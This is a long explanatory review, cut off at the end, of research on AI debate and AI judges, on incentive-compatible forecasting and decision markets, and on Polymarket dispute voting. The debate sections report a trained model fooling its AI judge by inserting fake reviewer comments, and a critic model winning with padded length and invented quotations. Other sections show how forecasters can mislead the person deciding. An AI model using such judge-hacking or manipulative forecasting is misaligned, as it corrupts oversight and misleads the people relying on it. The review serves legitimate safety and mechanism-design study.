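Here TP counts the correct answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores about 0.

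Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of these and 6 of the 30 wrong ones is right 87% of the time, and its verdicts have a correlation coefficient of 0.69 with the answers' correctness. If training then teaches the model to write more convincing mistakes, the judge might accept 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy would fall to 72% and its coefficient to 0.20. The coefficient shows more clearly than accuracy that the judge has almost stopped distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

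| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's reliability during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls | Declines steadily |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% | Holds | Stays stable much longer |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Holds | No judge |

Debate closed about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the runs with the judge alone and the run with known answers. This modest gain comes from only eight runs, three with the judge alone, four with debate and one with known answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but admit that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

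The behaviour after the peak matters more, because someone who needs an AI judge presumably doesn't have the correct answers and so can't see when accuracy starts to fall and stop there. With the judge alone, reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to drop, so someone who could see only the reward would have had reason to continue training. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

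Without Bob, Alice learned to write comments in the judge's voice. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by the time it was 60% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One problem was to count the possible orders in which a secretary could type letters after lunch. She always types the letter on top of a pile. Her boss adds nine letters in order during the day, and she finishes the eighth before lunch. Alice assumed that the ninth letter would always be typed first after lunch and answered 128. It could also arrive later or be finished before lunch, so the correct answer is 704. Alice's solution then included imaginary reviews, one of which ended "Correct. Easy win," and the judge accepted the solution.

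An experiment with a fifth of the training problems suggests why such tricks prevail. Training on the smaller set made the model noticeably worse on new problems when the reward was based on known answers, but the reward carried over better when it came from the judge alone. A trick that fools the judge tends to work on every problem, whereas a mathematical idea may work on only a few, so even a small number of exploitable problems could teach a model to exploit the judge on any problem.

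Debate sometimes helped the judge reject a wrong answer. In one problem, Alice calculated a minimum value for an expression using a condition that was necessary but not sufficient. Bob pointed out that her equation had only one real solution at that value instead of the required three, and the judge ruled against her.

### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. Without debate, Alice learned to fool it very quickly. A critique from Bob slowed this down, and a reply from Alice to the critique slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched what the standard judge had achieved with one critique. The reply made no difference with the standard judge, which was already staying reliable without it.

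Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it saw the reply. Kenton and colleagues consider this only tentative support for extra rounds, and they can't fully explain why debate kept the judge reliable.

Kenton and colleagues also say that judge hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Wang found some evidence that this gap is not the main explanation. The judge with 3 billion parameters had a bigger lead over the smaller model than the one with 7 billion had over the larger model, yet it failed first, about 3.5 times sooner on Wang's main measure. How well a judge could initially tell right answers from wrong ones better predicted how badly the model would eventually fool it. But Wang tested only 12 combinations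 of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations, and almost all the judges were at least as large as the models.

In another test, DeepMind's researchers instructed Alice to hide a subtle error in her solution and give a wrong final answer. At first she obeyed, and occasionally revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training she learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Her peak accuracy was close to that of an Alice without the instruction.

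The same recovery happened without Bob, so it isn't evidence for debate in particular. Debate again gave a higher peak and a steadier judge. When Bob also had instructions to mislead, he kept inventing errors and the weak judge kept believing him, though Alice improved about as much as before. As Kenton and colleagues say, this is a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to unlearn than a harmful goal a model acquired in training.

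### Critics that exploit the judge

DeepMind's favourable result depended on limiting Bob's critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer, and the judge favoured length so strongly that he won on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, which makes sense because if Bob always wins, r is zero for correct and incorrect solutions alike, and Alice is no longer rewarded for solving the problem. Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training leads to a hacked judge by default unless something restrains the players.

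Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while Alice must prepare for any attack. His prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was 1 − r, and late in training he rarely conceded. In a less technical account of the experiment, Kenton and colleagues report that he also used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge find catastrophic flaws.

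They don't mind in principle if Bob lies, because developers will use only Alice's first answer and Bob matters only through his effect on her reward. They compare him to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. But a word limit also stops Bob from explaining a subtle mistake properly, and the judge may then miss it.

Bob doesn't seem to lack knowledge. When the researchers rewarded him for saying whether a solution was correct, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too stubborn for Bob's knowledge to help, or its verdicts too noisy for him to learn from.

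Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on maths problems before a weaker AI judge. Accuracy rose in that work too, but the critics increasingly won with spurious objections. The model Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues restricted how long it could reason. DeepMind used harder problems and a more capable model. Either those choices or the word limit might explain the difference, but no experiment has tested them separately.

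More elaborate rules have not removed the problem. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained models to play prover-estimator debate, in which one side only has to assign probabilities to the other's claims. In theory, honesty can win this game, but ordinary training led the models to strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

### Whether the critic needs training

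The critic may not need to learn at all. Gould and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, used best-of-n selection as a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weaker model judge every pair. This let them vary how selectively they chose solutions, critiques or both, and check whether the winning solutions were correct.

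Choosing solutions to programming problems by the judge's score alone made them more persuasive but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the fall in accuracy, and using the most damaging critiques instead made no clear difference. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, adding a frozen critic did no better than using the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic (Bob) has to learn alongside the model it critiques (Alice).

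The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-n can only select among critiques that a model already writes, one question at a time, so it can't produce a trick that works on every question. If Alice gradually learns such a trick, a fixed critic may no longer be enough. The Arcadia study also used only 28 questions, and its estimates for the strongest critics were noisy. A second round of argument helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better.

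*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests debate without any training or selection. A stronger model proposes and defends a solution, another copy of that model agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges. Debate helped in three of five pairings, compared with showing the judge only the first model's side. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often it rejected correct ones.

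Debate helped only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to summarise. This pattern is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule. Both conditions can be tested with little effort before any training. Elasky and colleagues also found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, which fits DeepMind's finding that one critique was enough for the standard judge.

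An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained debaters to argue for assigned answers, half of them wrong, to reading questions, and found that the judge became more accurate. Because the debaters couldn't choose their answers, the study couldn't show whether training makes a model's own answers more correct.

### Correcting the judge during training

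Debate is meant to give the judge better information without changing the judge itself. Another approach is to keep retraining the judge on the answers that fool it. Reddy and Karmakar tested this by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs over 400 training steps. Three runs used a simple learned judge to supply the reward, and a fourth used the results of running the programs.

| Source of the reward | Judge's score at the end | True score at the end |
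|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Judge updated with another AI's verdicts | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Judge updated with test results | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Test results only | No judge | 0.46 |

With the frozen judge, the true score first rose to 0.62 and then fell by 90% as the model converged on useless programs about 17 tokens long. Updating the judge every 25 steps on a tenth of the recent programs prevented most of the decline. Real test results worked better than another AI's verdicts, which were off by 0.32 on average. The table covers one run of each kind, and the judge was deliberately crude, so the sizes of these differences may not carry over to better judges.

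The method needs true outcomes for at least some answers. All the debate experiments here also used tasks with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have measured the hacking. Developers most want AI judges for work such as open-ended research, where no answer key exists. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find persuasive but wrong arguments much harder to spot in such work than in mathematics, and they have not yet tested debate on it.

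## Forecasts used to choose an action

When the outcome becomes known, a proper scoring rule can reward honest forecasts without anyone judging the answers. But people often want forecasts to help them choose between actions, and afterwards they see only what happened under the action they chose. The forecasts for the other actions can't be checked, so a forecaster who has no stake in the decision can still gain by misleading the person who makes it.

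### Decision markets

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price is an estimate of the event's probability. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, which run one such market for each possible action. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who has to hire one of two developers. One market estimates the chance that the first developer will finish the project on time if hired, and another does the same for the second. The manager hires the developer with the better forecast and cancels all bets on the other. Hanson's name for governing with such markets is *futarchy*.

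In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm found a fault in this scheme, which is easiest to see with a single adviser. Suppose the adviser knows that action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.1. The person asking takes the action with the better forecast and pays the adviser by a version of the quadratic score,

1 − 2(o − q)²

where q is the forecast for the action taken, and o is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest forecast of p earns 1 − 2p(1 − p) on average.

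| Adviser's report | Action taken | Adviser's expected score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, B 0.1 | A | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| A 0.05, B 0.1 | B | 0.82 | 0.1 |

Lying about A raises the adviser's score from 0.50 to 0.82 and lowers the asker's probability of success by 0.4. The adviser's forecast for B is honest, and it scores well because a likely failure is easier to predict than a coin toss. The forecast for A is badly wrong, but nobody finds out because nobody tries A. The adviser had no initial stake in either action, so only the scoring rule gives it a reason to prefer B.

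The fault would do no harm if good actions were always the more predictable ones. If A succeeded with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.5, an honest forecaster would score 0.82 on average, while one who steered the asker to B would score only 0.50. But people tend to pay for advice when the promising options are uncertain.

Having many forecasters doesn't necessarily help. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The forecasters take turns, and each earns their own forecast's score minus the previous forecast's score. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

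If this expert reports honestly, the company invests in wind and the expert earns zero, because the expert has not improved the wind forecast. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company invests in solar. The expert then expects to earn 2/9 for the correction, and the company has a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of 2/5.

### Giving every action a chance

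Chen and colleagues repair the incentives by having the asker choose partly at random. Every action must have some chance of being the one taken, and the asker divides the adviser's score by that chance. Let d_A and d_B be the chances of taking A and B, and let s_A and s_B be the expected scores of the two forecasts. The adviser's expected pay is

d_A × (s_A / d_A) + d_B × (s_B / d_B) = s_A + s_B

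The chances cancel, so the adviser can't expect a higher score from steering the choice and does best by making each forecast as accurate as possible. Honest forecasts now have an expected total score of 0.50 + 0.82 = 1.32. Reporting A as 0.05 lowers A's expected score to 0.095 and the total to 0.915, even though the asker will still probably choose B after hearing the lie.

Chen and colleagues compare the asker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. Students have a reason to work on every question only if any of them might be marked and the less likely ones are worth proportionally more.

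The randomness is largely unavoidable. If the asker will certainly not take B, and two experts disagree only about B, any given report has the same expected pay for both experts, so no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for both. There are exceptions with a single adviser, but Chen and colleagues doubt they are of much practical use.

An obvious cost is that the asker must sometimes take an action that looks bad. Making this rarer increases the other cost, which is that payments swing more widely. With honest forecasts in the example, the figures are:

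| Chance of taking B | Loss in success probability | Payment if B is taken and fails | Payment if B is taken and succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 | 4.9 | −3.1 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 19.6 | −12.4 |
| 1% | 0.004 | 98 | −62 |

When the asker takes A, the adviser gets between 0.5 and 0.63 units. With a 1% chance of B, the adviser nearly always gets an amount in that range, but occasionally receives 98 or owes 62. Chen and colleagues prove that the most a market's organiser could have to pay grows without limit as the chance of any action approaches zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes this risk to a third party, though someone must still sometimes take action B.

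That may be hard to promise. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Suppose the asker claims to pick the better-looking action 95% of the time but in fact always picks it. An adviser who realises this compares 0.50/0.95 with 0.82/0.95, and the earlier lie again gets the better score.

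The adviser's expected pay doesn't depend on how likely the asker is to choose each action, so the asker can read the forecasts before setting those chances and give the worst-looking actions very small ones. But the guarantee covers only one forecast at a time. In a market, a trader who plans to trade again might first mislead the others and then profit from correcting them. This can happen in ordinary prediction markets too.

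### Paying for results

An asker who mainly wants to know what to do can pay for results instead. Chen and colleagues suggest offering one expert a percentage of the profit and asking which action to take. If the adviser in the two-action example gets 1 for a success and nothing for a failure, recommending A earns 0.5 on average and B earns 0.1. The asker can follow the advice every time and never has to choose at random.

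A stake in the outcome made answers worse in most of the earlier cases, but here it makes them better because the adviser and the asker gain from the same thing. But a recommendation contains much less information than a set of forecasts. An adviser would recommend A over B whether their chances were 0.5 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.89, and the asker couldn't tell which was the case.

The asker can get an honest forecast for the recommended action as well. One payment that does this, for a forecast q of success, is

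2qo − q²

The adviser receives 2q − q² if the chosen action succeeds and loses q² if it fails, where q is the forecast for that action. If the true chance of success is p, the best forecast is p, which earns p² on average. The adviser expects 0.25 from A and 0.01 from B, and so recommends A and truthfully reports 0.5. The forecast for B can be anything below 0.5, because the payment depends only on the forecast for A.

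This rule works because it rewards the adviser for bringing about a success, whereas the quadratic score rewards a good prediction of failure as much as a good prediction of success. Chen and colleagues show that such rules exist for anyone who wants to maximise an expected value. No such rule exists for someone who would rather toss a coin between two actions than take either one for certain.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2020) also have the expert choose the action, and they pay the expert in proportion to how well it turns out for the asker. As Hudson objects, the asker must then put a number on every outcome, which is hard when an action has many kinds of effects. The outcome might also change what the asker wants, or the asker's ability to report it. The measured result is also only a proxy for what the asker wants. For example, a share of this year's profit gives an adviser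 no reason to mention a lawsuit that is likely next year.

Boutilier's payments cancel a stake that the adviser already has, whereas a share of the profit adds one. Boutilier also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the quantity being forecast. For example, demand for a new product has to be the same whether or not the company develops it, so the company can always check the forecast in principle. This assumption removes the fault in decision markets, but it also excludes many of the decisions for which people would want a decision market.

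### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome simply because people read it. In an invented example, a newspaper forecasts the probability that a new bus route will survive its first year. People buy season tickets only if they expect the route to last. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, enough of them buy tickets to give the route a 0.9 chance of surviving. If the forecast is lower, the chance is 0.05.

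Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.05 are both *fixed points*, meaning that each equals the probability it produces. Under the quadratic score used above, 0.9 earns 0.82 on average and 0.05 earns 0.905, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy does better by announcing that the route will probably fail. In the earlier example of a bank run, checking the forecaster's record could have exposed the false announcement. Here the record would be excellent, because the forecast is accurate once people have acted on it.

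Proper scoring rules give higher scores on average when outcomes are closer to certain. This normally does no harm, since a weather forecaster can't make the weather more predictable. But a forecaster who can influence events has an incentive to make them more predictable, even if that benefits no one. Hudson gives the extreme example that a dead person is more predictable than a living one.

Sometimes no fixed point exists. In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast of 70% or less leads to a 90% risk, and any higher forecast leads to a 20% risk, so every forecast turns out wrong. A forecast of exactly 70%, the highest that leaves the patient without extra care, has the best expected score, 0.74. Any forecast that would get the patient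 extra care has an expected score of at most 0.18.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. Neither forecast would depend on how the hospital responds, but this method has the same fault as decision markets. If the forecaster honestly reports a 20% risk with extra care and 90% without, the hospital gives the care and the forecaster's expected score is 0.68. The forecaster can raise that to 0.82 by claiming that extra care would push the risk above 90%, because the hospital then withholds it.

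In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke propose a different solution for AI systems that only answer questions, which they call oracles. Their *counterfactual oracle* is scored only on answers that nobody reads in advance. After the oracle answers, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everybody until the outcome is known, and the operators then score it. People read and use the other answers. A scored answer can't influence the outcome, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its forecast.

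This is the right question for the hospital. Without a forecast the patient gets no extra care, so the oracle answers 90%, and the doctors who read this provide the care. If the hospital hides one forecast in 100, the average risk for these patients is 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 90% = 20.7%. Hiding forecasts adds 0.7 percentage points of risk, but it is needed to keep the oracle honest. As with random choices in a decision market, the asker must sometimes act without good advice.

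The answer is less useful for the bus route. Suppose that without any forecast, the route would have a 0.7 chance of surviving. The oracle reports 0.7, people read this and buy tickets, and the real chance rises to 0.9. The report gives the route's chance if nobody reads the forecast, so it is too low for the people who do read it. The method also assumes that the oracle's only aim is to maximize its score. An oracle with some other aim could use the unscored answers to pursue it.

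### Forecasters in competition

Hudson tries to get honest forecasts and a good decision without any random choices, by having at least two forecasters compete. Each one's score for the action taken is

own quadratic score − average quadratic score of the others

Other proper scoring rules would work as well. The scores always add up to zero. The asker believes the more favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best.

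Suppose Carol and Dan both know that A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with 0.1.

| Carol's forecasts | Dan's forecasts | Action taken | Carol's expected score | Dan's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, B 0.1 | A 0.5, B 0.1 | A | 0 | 0 |
| A 0.05, B 0.1 | A 0.05, B 0.1 | B | 0 | 0 |
| A 0.05, B 0.1 | A 0.5, B 0.1 | A | −0.405 | 0.405 |
| A 0.5, B 0.9 | A 0.5, B 0.1 | B | −1.28 | 1.28 |

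If Carol and Dan both tell the lie that benefited a single adviser, neither gains, because they can predict B equally easily. Dan can then do better by telling the truth about A. The asker believes his more favourable forecast and takes A, and Carol loses because her forecast for A was wrong. Exaggerating B's prospects also fails, because the asker then takes B and the outcome reveals the exaggeration.

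Hudson's main theorem is that honest forecasting is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report, and that in every equilibrium the asker takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may be false, though gross errors can be risky. If the asker is willing to choose at random among a few acceptable actions, the forecasters have a reason to be honest about all of them. Unlike the repair by Chen and colleagues, this doesn't require giving terrible actions any chance of being chosen.

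A further theorem shows that if the scoring treats all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can work. Such scoring is attractive because the asker doesn't have to put a value on each outcome, as they would if they paid for results. The theorem also means that nobody should expect this kind of honesty to arise by accident when an AI developer trains a model to predict accurately.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose B's real chance is 0.45, but only Carol knows this and Dan still believes 0.1. If both report honestly, the asker takes A and both score zero. If Carol reports B as 0.51, the asker takes B. Carol's forecast is only slightly off and Dan's is far off, so she expects to gain about 0.24. The asker's chance of success falls by only 0.05 in this example, but Carol has used what she knows to steer the decision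 towards the action on which she has an advantage. Hudson leaves unequal information to future work.

Two advisers could also divide the job. One recommends an action and gets a share of the result, and the other forecasts the outcome of that action and is paid by a proper scoring rule. This works even when they know different things, as long as the forecaster can't influence the recommendation. But the asker again has to measure how good the result is.

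Hudson tested the competitive scheme in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker usually picked actions with high expected value according to the forecasts. Hudson deliberately let training account for how a forecast affects the decision, so that a model could learn to manipulate the decision.

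With ordinary scoring, the model's forecasts for the actions taken became very accurate, but its average accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decisions stopped improving at about the same time. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decisions kept getting better. In a second experiment, Hudson took a model that had already learned to manipulate and trained it with zero-sum scoring on two slightly different forecasts from that same model. This reduced the manipulation faster than removing the incentive to manipulate.

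This is encouraging, partly because the two forecasts differed, as they would if real forecasters disagreed. But both came from one model with the same inputs, so there was hardly any chance to test Dan's situation, in which the rival knows something important that he doesn't. The simulation also contained nothing like a real decision, where the asker has to describe the possible actions in enough detail. For example, if a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasts can still influence which dish the diner orders.

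### Whether prices show what an action causes

Even honest forecasts may answer the wrong question. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that prices in decision markets show what tends to accompany an action, not what the action causes. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, mostly because they are also richer, thinner and healthier in other ways. Someone betting on a stranger's survival should therefore consider the stranger's vitamin D level even if vitamin D has no effect on survival.

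Dynomight's main example is a market on Tesla's share price if the board fires Elon Musk. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would add $5 to the price. They have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If the rumour is true, the chair's hostility would cost the company $50 a share in other ways. Traders think there is a 40% chance the rumour is true if the board fires Musk, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. (The figures are invented.) The expected change in the share price is $5 − $20 = −$15 if Musk goes and −$2.50 if he stays. The forecasts favour keeping him, although every trader believes that firing him would raise the share price.

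Letting the market make the decision takes the chair's motives out of it, but part of the problem remains. In another example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organiser flips the coin whose contract has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin. If traders expect to learn which way coin B lands before the market closes, they should pay almost $1 for a contract on it. If it always lands heads, the price will rise and they will win. If it always lands tails, the price will fall, the organiser will flip coin A, and they will get their money back.

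Hanson, in *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances*, replied that market prices differ from simple statistics because traders use everything they know about causes, and those with better estimates take money from those with worse ones. If the traders and the decision maker reason about decisions the same way, the price should be the estimate the decision maker wants. When Dynomight asked whether this meant that prices converge on causal probabilities, Hanson answered that they converge on whatever estimate is most profitable, and that this is also the best estimate for making decisions.

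As a reader pointed out under Hanson's post, that doesn't fully answer the Tesla example. The traders in that example reason correctly about causes. The rumour affects the price because the bets pay out according to what happens to Tesla after a firing, including whatever the chair does next.

Bolton Bailey then ran the coin example as a real market, revealing the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close. Traders bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted, but after the truth came out, the closing prices reflected the real chances. Dynomight responded with a version in which the problem can last until the end. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals the truth about coin B.

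It is possible to work out a fair price for coin B in this version. The market is equally likely to close before the truth comes out as after it. Let b be the chance that coin B always lands heads, and let U be its price before anybody knows. Ignoring interest and assuming that coin B has the higher price, U must satisfy

U = ½ × b + ½ × [b + (1 − b) × U]

where the last term is the refund if the coin turns out to be the bad one. This gives U = 2b/(1 + b), which is about 74 cents when b is 0.59. If the market then closes early, the organiser flips the worse coin. The mistake is tiny in this case, but the same would happen for any b above 0.43. A coin with a 43% chance of heads could have a higher price than one with a 60% chance.

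In his second reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are badly biased in both versions of the coin market. He attributes the bias to decisions based on information that arrives after traders have set the price. He had discussed this problem since 1999 and recommends ways to avoid it. Organisers can announce a decision just before making it and allow people with inside knowledge to trade. If the right time to decide is uncertain, they can hold a new market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options. Choosing at random also works.

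Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can make traders bid their true beliefs if the organiser cancels bets whenever the price is too low. Suppose two sets of beliefs agree about what happens when the bets stand and differ only about what happens when they are cancelled. Any contract is worth the same under both, so you can't tell from its price which is true. Chen and colleagues make a very similar argument that every action needs some chance of being chosen, and random choices solve both problems for the same reason.

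Hanson and Dynomight agree more than their titles suggest. Both accept that information arriving between the price and the decision biases the price, and that random decisions remove this bias. They mostly disagree about how easy it is to avoid such information in practice. Hanson's precautions seem sensible for a board that can meet on a fixed date and whose members' knowledge is already reflected in the price.

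They are less convincing when the traders themselves hold the missing information. Suppose a town will build an expensive fountain if traders predict higher incomes with it than without it. Some critics of futarchy argue that approval of such a luxury could become a sign that traders privately expect good times. People would then pay more for contracts that apply if the town builds the fountain, making approval more likely even though everyone knows the fountain wastes money. This could happen without an insider at the town hall, so allowing officials to trade wouldn't prevent it. We don't know how often it would happen, because very few organisations have let such markets make decisions.

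### A contest over grants

Optimism, a cryptocurrency project that gives grants to developers, tried this in 2025. According to its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, a decision market and Optimism's usual Grants Council each picked five projects from the same list of 22. Each chosen project could receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The aim was to increase, over 84 days, the value of the assets deposited in applications on Optimism's family of networks. After removing 4,122 suspected bots, Optimism counted 430 forecasters in the market, who made 5,898 trades with play money.

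The market and the council each picked five projects and agreed on two. Deposits grew by about $32.5 million more for the market's picks than for the council's, mainly because of one project, Balancer & Beets. The council had ranked it sixth, one point short of its top five. The market picked the two projects that grew most and also the one that did worst. The two lists differed by only three projects, so the result is weak evidence about which method is better. A commenter who spoke for part of the council said its members had received little more than a list of names. Optimism's staff replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process.

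The forecasts were far too high. For the five winners they added up to about $239 million, but the actual increase was about $31 million. Rocket Pool had the highest forecast, $59 million, and showed no increase, apparently because of confusion over which deposits counted. Optimism suggests several reasons, including that forecasters used play money and so lost nothing by exaggerating, and that a project's supporters could help it win a grant by bidding up its forecast. Boutilier's payments try to cancel this second kind of incentive, an outside stake in the decision, and 100,000 tokens would easily outweigh anything a forecaster could lose in play money.

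Forecasters estimated only how much each project would grow if it received a grant, and the projects with the highest estimates won. A project that would have grown by $50 million anyway would beat one that would grow by $40 million with a grant and not at all without one. To find where grants do the most good, the market would also have needed a forecast of each project's growth without a grant, and the difference between the two forecasts. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* examines the effect of the grants themselves separately, using a regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just above and just below a cutoff.

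## Polymarket disputes settled by voters with bets

Whenever people are paid for accurate forecasts, somebody has to decide what happened. In Optimism's grants contest, traders lost only play money because of confusion about this. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, people bet real money on elections, wars and company news, and the ruling determines who gets paid. Holders of a cryptocurrency judge the most contested cases, and some of them have bet on the answer.

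### How Polymarket settles a question

Traders on Polymarket can buy "Yes" or "No" contracts on each question. Each question has written rules that name the sources of evidence, set a deadline and are meant to cover awkward cases. Polymarket tells traders to read the rules before betting, because the outcome depends on them and not on the question's title.

Once the event seems to be over, somebody proposes an outcome and deposits a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the outcome stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. Anyone who objects must deposit an equal bond, and the objection leads to a new proposal. If somebody objects to that proposal too, the question goes to a vote among holders of the UMA token, a cryptocurrency run by a separate project of the same name.

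According to UMA's *FAQs*, an objector who turns out to be right receives half of the proposer's bond, and one who is wrong loses their own. Assuming $750 bonds and a single round of dispute, someone without a bet needs to be more than two thirds sure before objecting, since being right brings $375 and being wrong costs $750. A trader who would also collect $10,000 if the objection succeeded can expect to gain with only a 7% chance of success. Bonds of this size can deter frivolous objections, but they don't deter people with large bets from making objections that are unlikely to succeed.

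Before the vote, people argue about the evidence for a day or two on Discord, a chat service. To vote, holders must *stake* their tokens, or lock them up for a time, and each staked token counts as one vote. Voters submit their choices in secret on the first day and reveal them on the second. An outcome wins if it gets 65% of all staked tokens and voters use at least 5 million tokens in total. Otherwise the question moves to another round.

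A voter who picks the losing side, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1% of their stake. UMA's *DVM 2.0* explains that the voters on the winning side share these losses in proportion to their stakes. Suppose 20 million tokens are staked, and holders of 4 million vote for the losing side or don't vote. They lose 4,000 tokens in total. Someone with 10,000 tokens on the winning side gains 2.5 tokens, and someone with the same stake on the losing side loses 10.

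### Why voters follow the majority

UMA calls these voters correct or incorrect, but the payments depend only on what the majority chose. Let g be the gain from being in the majority, L the loss from being in the minority, and m the chance that the majority will vote "Yes". Leaving out bets, the expected advantage of voting "Yes" over voting "No" is

(g + L) × (2m − 1)

This is positive when m is above one half and negative when it is below, regardless of which answer the voter believes is correct. Suppose a voter is 90% sure that "Yes" is correct but thinks there is only a 30% chance that the majority will vote for it. With the gains and losses above, voting "Yes" leaves the voter with 5 fewer tokens on average than voting "No".

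UMA relies on the truth being a *Schelling point*, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Voters do best by voting truthfully if they expect everyone else to, but they do just as well by following the largest holder, or the latest post on Discord, if they expect everyone else to do that. Relying on the truth to be the Schelling point seems reasonable for the winner of a football match, but it is less reasonable when informed people disagree about what the question means.

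UMA's FAQs say that voters have a reason to vote with the majority, and that secret voting stops them from copying one another. When UMA votes on its own governance, it doesn't take tokens from voters in the minority, so that holders can express their personal opinions. That exception makes sense only if the penalty would otherwise discourage holders from voting for what they believe.

Secrecy also doesn't stop people from announcing their votes. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026, Barron's) describes a $12 million market on whether President Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. When reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about the Iran war, he said he had. Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one.

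On 29 March the market's probability that the two had spoken began to climb, eventually reaching 96.5%. A voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced a "Yes" on Discord, though there was no fresh news of a call. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market paid out on "No".

Neither move followed new evidence about a phone call. Polymarket asks voters to take its statements into account, so some voters who switched may have accepted its reading of the rules. Others may have switched because they expected everyone else to. Trading continues during the vote, so by then the price is also largely a forecast of the verdict.

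### What a bet is worth to a voter

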